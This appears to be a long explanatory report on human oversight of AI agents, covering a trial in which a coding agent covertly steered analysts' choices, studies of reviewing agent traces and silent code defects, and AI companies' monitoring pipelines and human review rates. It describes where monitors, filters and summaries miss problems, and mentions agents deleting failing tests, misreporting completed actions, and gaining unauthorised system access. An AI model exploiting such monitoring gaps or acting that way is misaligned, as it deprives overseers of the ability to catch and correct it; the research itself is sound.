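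In the trial, 50 analysts, all causal inference practitioners, had to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or close it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

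That left the analysts with four choices of method. They could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). They could compare how farms changed after joining the service, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences. They also had to decide whether to estimate the effect on the farms that had joined or on all members, and whether to give large farms more weight. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points. That was enough to move it across the board's threshold.

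For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify any data, and to concede if the data clearly supported the other option.

They went with the agent's option 86% of the time, where an agent with no influence would have scored 50%. If the coin favoured a particular option, then, analysts chose it about 86% of the time, and if the coin went against it, about 14% of the time. The difference between these is the effect of the coin flip:

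86% − 14% = 72 percentage points.

Analysts who had already taken a side were almost as easily swayed. About 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. The researchers could also use the four coin flips and the one for the final recommendation to correctly predict 82% of the analysts' decisions to expand or close the service. Always guessing the more common decision would have been right 61% of the time.

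The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was less certain. The estimated effect was 17 points, but it could have been due to chance. The earlier choices may have largely settled the answer by this stage.

### Influence without error

None of the options was wrong, so the 86% measures the agent's influence on people, not the harm it did. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight the farms loses nothing by taking a colleague's suggestion. The trial had no group with a human colleague, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed a person just as readily.

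The analysts' work may even have been better for the agent's help. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 reports that they had chosen to. People who decline an AI agent may differ from those who accept one, so this comparison is much weaker than the one based on coin flips. (The researchers registered their plan for analysing the trial only after the first 17 participants had started, KIberblick notes.)

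The larger risk appears when many people use the same agent. Suppose ten analysts study the same service. If they choose their methods independently, some will find that it works and some that it doesn't, and the board can see from the disagreement that the answer depends on how one measures productivity. If they all use an agent that favours the same methods, most of them will probably agree, and the result will look solid. Each analyst's work might contain no mistakes, but the board would have lost its best sign that the result was uncertain. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about this kind of false consensus.

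The agent's influence would be hard to discover by asking the analysts. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Klein's interviewers avoided asking experts "why" for much the same reason.

Still, the 15% doesn't prove that the other analysts were unaware of the influence. The researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and a good argument justifies a choice no matter who thought of it first. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

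IT之家 lists two remedies that the researchers suggest. The agent could present the best case for both options, or it could ask for the user's view before giving its own. The first resembles the debate in the fact-checking study, which kept people from over-relying on the AI but didn't make them more accurate. It may suit judgement calls better, since they have no right answer. Asking for the user's view first wouldn't preserve analysts' independence, because many who had taken a side gave it up anyway, but it would leave a record of who had changed their mind.

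*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), cites the 86% when it proposes that AI companies plant flawed proposals among those sent to staff for approval and count how many the staff reject. That would be a useful test, but we can't predict its result from the trial, because people who accept a defensible suggestion 86% of the time might still reject a bad one.

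### A summary worth a hundred examples

The fact-checkers and analysts never had to rely on a summary of a record too long to read. A 2026 experiment came closer to that situation, although it used AI models in place of people. It was intended as a small-scale version of a problem that AI developers expect to face, in which agents produce thousands of pieces of research and someone has to draw an overall conclusion from them.

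The researchers invented 48 languages, with grammar rules modelled on real ones. For each language, a strong AI model studied 100 translated phrases and wrote a short summary of the grammar, often limited to 150 tokens (roughly a hundred words). A much weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate new phrases or to judge whether an existing translation was correct. All the models had a glossary, so only the grammar was unknown.

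The most useful summaries came from Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives Gemma's accuracy at translating with its best one.

| What Gemma had, besides the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 worked examples | 40% |
| The summary | 43% |
| The summary and the examples | 50% |

The difference between 40% and 43% is within the margin of error, so the summary was about as good as the whole set of examples. In 39 of the 48 languages, having both was better than having only the examples.

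When Gemma only had to judge translations, the best summary helped it more than all 100 examples did. Its accuracy reached up to 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, couldn't use the summary to translate at all, but the summary raised its accuracy at judging translations from 51% to 64%. This is encouraging for scalable oversight because Qwen could partly check work it couldn't do.

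This experiment is the strongest evidence here for summaries, because it compares a summary directly with the raw signal. The same reader, Gemma, took the same test with each and did at least as well with the summary. In translation, Gemma did better with the summary than even with the complete list of true grammar rules. This was still true when the researchers cut that list down to the rules in the summary, so the advantage came from stating the rules in a form Gemma could use. The meter that shows reactor operators how close their coolant is to boiling similarly gives them information in a form they can use.

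### A good translator who wrote poor summaries

Most of this benefit depended on which model wrote the summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could translate 93% of the phrases itself, close to Opus's 99%, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples would. So an agent can be very good at a task and still explain poorly what it has learned.

One of the languages put a prefix on the object of a sentence if the object was an animal. Opus described this rule correctly in its summary. Sonnet wrote that the prefix marked a singular object, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote that it marked a plural subject. All three stated their rules equally firmly, so a reader with only one summary couldn't have told whether it was right. A reader who also had the examples could have found a phrase that contradicted a wrong rule.

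This is a reason to keep the examples available even when the summary alone scores as well. But the experiment paired the examples only with a good summary, so it doesn't show whether Gemma would have detected the contradiction.

Summaries can also convey doubt. When the researchers scrambled the word order in half of the examples, Opus's summaries often did not give a fixed order, while Sonnet's still did. A reviewer with Opus's summary would at least have had a reason to look at the examples.

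### What grammar leaves out

Gemma and human reviewers have different weaknesses. Gemma can read 100 examples without getting bored, but it is bad at working out the rules behind them, so a summary is especially valuable to it. A person might learn more from the examples but get through fewer of them. People also often check a machine's work less carefully after it has been reliable for a while. Gemma doesn't, so the experiment could not measure this effect.

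None of the summarising models had an incentive to mislead the reader either. A model hiding something could write a summary that was clear, easy to use and wrong in one place.

The average score also barely reflects whether a summary includes rare findings. Each wrong translation the researchers made up for Gemma to judge broke a single rule, and they chose rules in proportion to how often they came up in the examples. Suppose an exception matters in two phrases out of a hundred. A reader who had to guess whenever it came up, but was otherwise perfect, would lose only one percentage point, so a summary could omit the exception and score almost as well. When space was short, the models dropped some rules, and Opus was the best at keeping the ones that covered the most phrases. That is sensible for a translator, but an overseer may care most about a case that comes up only once.

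Grammar is also unusually easy to summarise, because the same few rules explain many phrases. An agent, by contrast, might delete a failing test at step 140 of 212 and do nothing similar in any other step. The experiment is therefore more relevant to summaries of a large body of research than to summaries of a single run. Researchers have tested single-run summaries more directly by giving people the records of real agents.

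### Receiving an assessment and making one

None of these experiments measured how quickly people noticed the first signs of trouble, so none directly tests the prediction that a computer's assessment makes people slower to notice. The experiments with flight planners and fact-checkers come closest, because in both, people missed more of the computer's mistakes when they saw its conclusion. But the fact-checkers also got more sentences right when the computer was correct, and an assessment that names a problem a person would have missed will presumably make that person faster.

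The prediction also assumes that a person either receives an assessment or makes one alone. Two of the experiments found useful arrangements in between. The AI fact-checker could search the web and leave people to decide what the pages meant, and the blood-bank software let the technologists do the identification before it commented. But having people make their own assessment first shouldn't be relied on too much, since many of the analysts dropped theirs when the agent disagreed.

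Whether a summary helps a reviewer notice problems could depend on what it contains. A summary that explains how a language works gives the reader expectations, and a phrase that breaks them will stand out. If a summary only reports that an agent finished its task and that the tests pass, the reader has a conclusion and nothing to compare it with. Researchers could test this by planting a problem that starts with small signs in a set of agent runs, giving reviewers the same runs with one kind of summary or the other, and recording the step at which each reviewer first becomes suspicious.

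## People checking an AI agent's work from its record

A trace is the record of an AI agent's steps, shown with any explanations and summaries. It gives a supervisor more detail than a one-paragraph summary and is easier to read than a raw transcript. The supervisor can skim the headings and open only the steps that look odd, but this works only if the steps where something went wrong look odd.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find an agent's mistakes from its record, in three studies with twelve people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its display lists the plan, describes each action, summarises groups of actions and keeps screenshots of the browser. The participants all worked for a large technology company and had used AI agents before.

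### The price of an aquarium ticket

In the opening study, each person gave the agent three tasks at once, since people often do other things while an agent works. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they went four times a year. The family had two adults and children aged five and two. The answer is

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets) − (annual passes),

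so a $5 error in the price of one child's ticket changes the answer by $20.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three then reached the correct answer. A total that includes the estimate looks the same as one based on the aquarium's own prices, just as a calculated flow rate on a control-room screen looks like a measured one.

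The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

One person noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

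The task was part of the problem, because no display could have shown which ticket price was the right one to use. Prices varied from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest and one the weekend price.

### Three ways to summarise a run

Many participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. They asked twelve people, eight of them from the first study, to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The full trace was always available beside the shorter display.

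The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short answer with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The third display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made, with little emphasis on the order of events. For a museum membership, for example, it might list the assumption that the family would bring no guests.

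| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the gap between 9 and 15 out of 23 may have arisen because the flowchart's wrong answers were harder to spot. People also spent longer on the list of requirements and consulted the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that the list was not connected to what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this inconvenience may have helped by making people think harder.

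Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, according to their explanations. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A reasonable process is some evidence that an answer is right, but a description of the process shows much more about what the agent set out to do at each step than about how well it did it.

In one task from the opening study, for example, the agent had to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website. In most of the failed attempts, the heading of the appetizer section was visible on the page, but the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes under it. A flowchart of such a run would have one box for opening the page and another for collecting the recipes. Both boxes would be accurate, and a person who would have planned the task the same way would have no reason to object.

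Evidence could reassure people in much the same way. Some accepted a wrong answer because the display included a screenshot for every point they could think of, even though they had not looked at all the screenshots.

The list of requirements was better at showing what was missing. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other displays gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

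### The same errors, found a little faster

For the last study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the original, and were supposed to spend about five minutes on each answer. Half the answers were wrong.

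| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

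The counts here are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose with the new display only because people rejected two fewer correct answers (false alarms) than with the original.

Catching the same errors in 15% less time would still be useful, but with twelve people, the margins of error are very wide. The effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the effect on speed could be zero. The increase in confidence when people were wrong is barely distinguishable from no change.

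If that increase is real, it matters more than the seconds saved. With the original display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a company could have sent hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, and their hesitation no longer helped to separate good approvals from bad ones.

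The green ticks may be responsible, because the researchers filled them in from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A product that generated its checklist from the agent's reasoning would have the same weakness. A separate program that compared the claims with the screenshots might reduce it.

Participants could also use the browser to do the tasks themselves, and many did. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, because someone who repeats the whole task hardly needs a trace. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

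### Defects that pass the tests

A person who opens the right screenshot can see that the agent never scrolled down, but a software fault may show no symptom until somebody runs the right test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where people's checking for such faults fails.

In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and visibly failed the supplied checks in another. In the remaining one, the code passed those checks but had a silent defect. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

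In one task, the program had to calculate what a member owed, but the agent's code ignored refunds. If a member was charged $40 and then refunded $40, the program gave a balance of $40 instead of zero. It gave the correct balance for any example without a refund, so a person could run it many times on such examples without finding the error.

The researchers traced 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects.

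| How far the person got | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) | Both rounds (71 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect, by this or another route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

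People left the defect in place in 43 attempts. In six of these, they relied on the required tests alone. In 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they had output that revealed the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant. In the remaining four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

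Most of these attempts failed because nobody had made a suitable sensor, one of the links in Klein and colleagues' chain from a fault to the person who notices it. A test that included a refund would have worked, but to think of writing it, a person has to suspect the refunds or at least go through the requirements one at a time.

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. In the second round, more of their checks were relevant to the task and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Among people who had evidence that revealed the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. People fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

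Some of this improvement probably came from practice, and some may have come from suspicion. One participant said that the first results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Knowing that someone has planted defects makes the task different from reviewing ordinary work. The results also gave participants prompt correction, like that which weather forecasters get.

People's confidence was again a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where they left the defect in place, and their average rating barely changed between rounds. Time was more informative, with an average of 10.8 minutes spent on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, although fixing a defect also takes time. They also spent more of the time not typing in successful attempts (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because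 they were reading or thinking, so a manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily pick the wrong ones.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came in the next task after the failure, people fixed 12 of 24. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. One success could plausibly be enough to restore people's trust, but the second figure comes from just six people, so this needs a larger experiment.

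### What developers do instead of reading everything

Working developers use shortcuts that resemble the mistakes in these experiments. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from one large company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, writing standing instructions and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they usually gave it small tasks. They concentrated on reviewing the result.

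The agent often wrote more code than the developers could read closely. Many took the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code worked. They also skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and told the interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

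The experiments show how the first two shortcuts can fail. An agent can follow a good plan but forget to scroll down, and code can pass its tests while ignoring refunds. Dhanorkar and colleagues nevertheless regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. The shortcuts can also be sensible when poor code would do little harm, as in a quick prototype for a demonstration. One developer still read and approved every line of software that other systems depended on.

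Even a careful review of an agent's code can miss actions the agent took along the way, such as deleting a file or reading a password, because these may leave no trace in the finished program. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

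Looking closely at an agent's request for permission may not help if the request shows too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 to requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a request to run a short script also approves whatever the script contains. The valve light at Three Mile Island likewise showed a command and not its result.

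### Approving one command after another

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But the developers in the interviews already put much of their effort into plans, and a sound plan doesn't guarantee that each command is safe.

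Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was known. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one of the agent's requests with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

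These figures probably understate how well people check commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious, and the rate fell during a session, as one would expect if people stop reading requests that are almost always fine.

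### Does experience build a sense for trouble?

Approving requests all day may dull a person's attention, but months of working with an agent could still teach them to notice when something is going wrong. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had started to treat unusually long runs and conversations with too many turns as warning signs, because they had seen agents lose track of the task in such cases.

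The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a large number of Claude Code sessions. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

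Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting. Their higher rate of interruptions may reflect "more honed instincts" for when to step in. Users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less, so the data count against the view that experienced users approve everything without paying attention.

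But these figures don't show that people interrupted at the right moments. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns. A user who interrupts nine times may have caught nine of the ten mistakes or none of them. To judge the user's instincts, we would need to know how many of the interrupted turns were going wrong and how many of the uninterrupted ones were. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. That figure is ambiguous too, since most of those turns may have been fine.

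Many interruptions also had little to do with noticing trouble. In a sample that Anthropic's own model classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already got enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. A person who approves every action can correct the agent at the next request, so has less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten.

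*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a less reassuring pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months.

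Yu and colleagues think reviewers became habituated and inspected the code less, because those whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less. If the agents had been improving, approval should have risen with the date, but it hardly did. It rose with a person's own experience of reviewing agents' work. Reviewers could still have learned, correctly, which kinds of change they could trust. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't tell whether the extra approvals came from justified trust or from habit.

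*Looks Fine to Me* did measure success, and it suggests that knowing the subject matters more than knowing the agent. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result makes sense. A person who has written billing software has probably dealt with refunds and may think to test them, whatever tool wrote the code.

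Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports something similar from about 400,000 sessions. When a session ran into trouble, users whom a model rated as experts in the task still had a success that the record could confirm in 15% of cases, compared with 4% for novices. The ratings are partly circular, because the model judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the other way around, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. It is also unclear how much of the experts' advantage came from noticing the trouble and how much from knowing how to fix it.

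If knowledge of the subject helps people catch an agent's mistakes, a company has to consider how its reviewers will get that knowledge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. Their paper relies mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI, and the colonoscopy studies give this claim only mixed support. The silent-defect study doesn't settle the question. Heavy users of agents were no worse at catching defects, but the researchers observed each person only once, and today's heavy users may well have learned to program before they had agents.

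## AI developers who watch their agents through flags and summaries

A developer who reviews a coding agent's work usually knows what they asked for and has the agent's record in front of them. Safety staff at an AI company have to watch many agents that other people started, on tasks the staff may know little about. As of August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time, according to a company figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite in their November report for Apollo Research. Nobody can follow 30,000 agents, so the staff use other AI systems to choose what to review.

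### From the transcript to the person

Suppose one of these agents deletes a failing test at step 140 of 212. A monitor, an AI system that reads other AI systems' activity, goes through the transcript afterwards and flags it if it classes the deletion as possibly improper. Safety staff will almost certainly never see an unflagged transcript. Software filters the flagged transcripts, an AI model summarises them, and people review a small number by hand. Pistillo and colleagues describe this process for Anthropic's internal agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separately covers controls that block some actions before they happen.

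The deletion can drop out at any of these steps. The monitor may take it for routine tidying, the filter may rank it below flags that look more serious, and the summary may mention only that the agent "updated the tests". Even with the full transcript open, a person may read step 140 and see nothing odd in it. Someone notices the problem only if every step succeeds, so

chance of noticing = chance of a flag × chance of selection once flagged × chance that the reader recognises the problem.

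If these chances were 90%, 50% and 80%, people would notice 36% of such deletions. A perfect monitor would raise that to only 40%, but a filter that let every real problem through would double it to 72%.

Those percentages are invented, and few real ones exist for the steps after a flag is raised. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agents' transcripts to measure what automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the human reviewers who come after them. They also quote Anthropic acknowledging that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review.

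### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic has published more about an earlier system that also uses summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company watched for misuse after releasing a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer.

Developers usually monitor an AI model with a classifier that scores one exchange at a time. This works badly when the harm is visible only across many exchanges. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site, or from a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Each click looks the same in both cases, so a person who read one transcript from the click farm would miss the fraud too.

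In hierarchical summarisation, a model first summarises each interaction separately. An interaction can include images and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words), and its summary is a few hundred tokens long. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses the system. For example, 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each would total 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once, but 300-token summaries of them would total 90,000. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions, which a human reviewer can open to check its conclusions.

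The summarising model also receives definitions of several tiers of harm, with examples, and assigns the activity to one tier. Sumers and colleagues use the tier to decide which reports go to a person.

They also instruct the model to flag plainly harmful activity that the definitions don't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which nobody had listed. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms would have been less likely to flag these. But almost anyone would recognise buying bomb ingredients as dangerous, so the example doesn't show how the system would handle harmful activity that looks innocent to people who haven't seen it before.

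### How good the summaries were

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions, from both internal tests and real use, with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for judging harm. A summary with minor faults could still pass.

A 2% rate of serious omissions matters much less for patterns than for single events. If omissions were independent, the chance that all the summaries would leave out something that happened in k interactions would be

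0.02ᵏ,

which is 1 in 50 for something that happened once and 1 in 2,500 for something that happened twice. Omissions probably aren't independent, because a model that treats a certain kind of click as trivial may do so every time. Still, a click farm with hundreds of interactions gives the summariser many chances to record what is going on. An agent that deletes one test gives it one chance, and the report on the whole set of summaries could then drop the deletion even if the first summary included it.

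The reports on whole patterns of use were harder to check. Reviewers read the report first, and if they agreed that it pointed to possible misuse, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample was a sensible precaution, since the model had chosen the citations. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable and used the reviewers' judgements to tune the system. But a reviewer who read a reassuring report had no reason to open any interactions, so this procedure, though good at exposing false alarms, is poor at exposing harms that the report left out.

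Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That could mean there was little serious misuse, which is plausible for a new feature in a model that often refused harmful requests.

The system was designed to detect people misusing Claude. Anthropic's internal monitoring is meant to detect problems caused by Claude itself, so the 2025 ratings don't apply to it. A user's request often reveals their aims, but an agent can go wrong on an ordinary request. Newer models may well write better summaries, but the experiment with invented languages showed that a good agent can be a poor summariser. Pistillo and colleagues add that a monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches.

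### About 50 transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues worked out the scale of Anthropic's internal monitoring from its August risk report and another Anthropic publication. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50. The flag rate implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, a number Anthropic has not published.

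| | Transcripts a week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50–100 million | 100% |
| Monitors flag | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| People review by hand | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

People therefore review 50 of 100,000 flags, or one in 2,000, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

Anthropic could hire more reviewers, but not enough to read everything. If each transcript took ten minutes, the flagged ones alone would occupy about 420 people working 40 hours a week. Reading every transcript would take between 210,000 and 420,000 people. Most of them would spend their weeks on transcripts with nothing wrong in them, and people miss the most problems when problems are rare. No company could do without machines to select transcripts, so the choice is which machines to use and how well they should select.

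How the transcripts are selected largely determines what people can notice. Suppose the reviewers drew their 50 transcripts at random from the flags. Each flagged transcript would have a one in 2,000 chance of being drawn. The reviewers would have an even chance of seeing a given problem at least once that week only if it appeared in about 1,400 of the flagged transcripts. Even if they were as skilled as the experienced neonatal nurse, they would hardly ever see the transcripts where that skill was needed.

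The filter may work far better than a random draw, as it is meant to. If it puts the most serious cases at the top, 50 a week could be plenty. Real problems would also be more common among the cases people see, which should help them stay alert, as with the high-risk pile of mammograms in the Swedish trial. But if the filter ranks cases by how closely they resemble known problems, reviewers will mostly see familiar kinds of problems. They can't tell from the 50 transcripts whether the filter is picking the most serious cases or the most familiar ones.

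Reviewers who see only flagged transcripts also get little practice with ordinary ones. The nurses judged each sign against what was normal for that baby, and a reviewer needs a similar sense of what agents usually do. Many of Anthropic's staff presumably develop that sense by working with agents every day.

The figure of 50 counts only dedicated safety review. Employees who start the agents also see some of their work, although the developers in the interview study seldom watched an agent while it ran. If the AI summaries cover many flags at once, staff may also learn something about cases they never open. All these figures come from Anthropic's most-used internal platform and don't measure coverage elsewhere.

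Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's March 2026 account of its internal monitoring that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts, or one to ten in every 100,000, went to human review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share. The comparison is rough, because the companies may count transcripts differently and reviewers may not read every transcript closely. OpenAI monitors its strongest models in most, but not all, of the settings where it uses them, and lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

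### Minutes, hours and weeks

Automated monitors also find problems sooner. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

Anthropic reports that people almost always do their reviews within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. That is soon enough to learn from an agent's mistake but usually too late to stop it.

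Pistillo and colleagues worry about many flags arriving at once. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. This is a worst case, since reviewers would speed up in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues concede. The flags would also probably be so similar that a few dozen would reveal the cause. Grouping similar flags would help, as it would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, provided that an unrelated problem didn't end up in the same group.

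An alarm can instead go to the person who gave the agent its task. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that can pause a session and ask the user to inspect the agent's actions. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Because users know what the agent was supposed to do, they already have expectations that a safety reviewer would have to form from scratch. But they may also want the work finished, which gives them a reason to let the agent continue.

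OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Because OpenAI already knew about these cases, the test can't show how the monitor handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### A search that missed some transcripts

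Companies also use AI to search old transcripts, and one such search at Anthropic covered a great deal but left a gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cybersecurity tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

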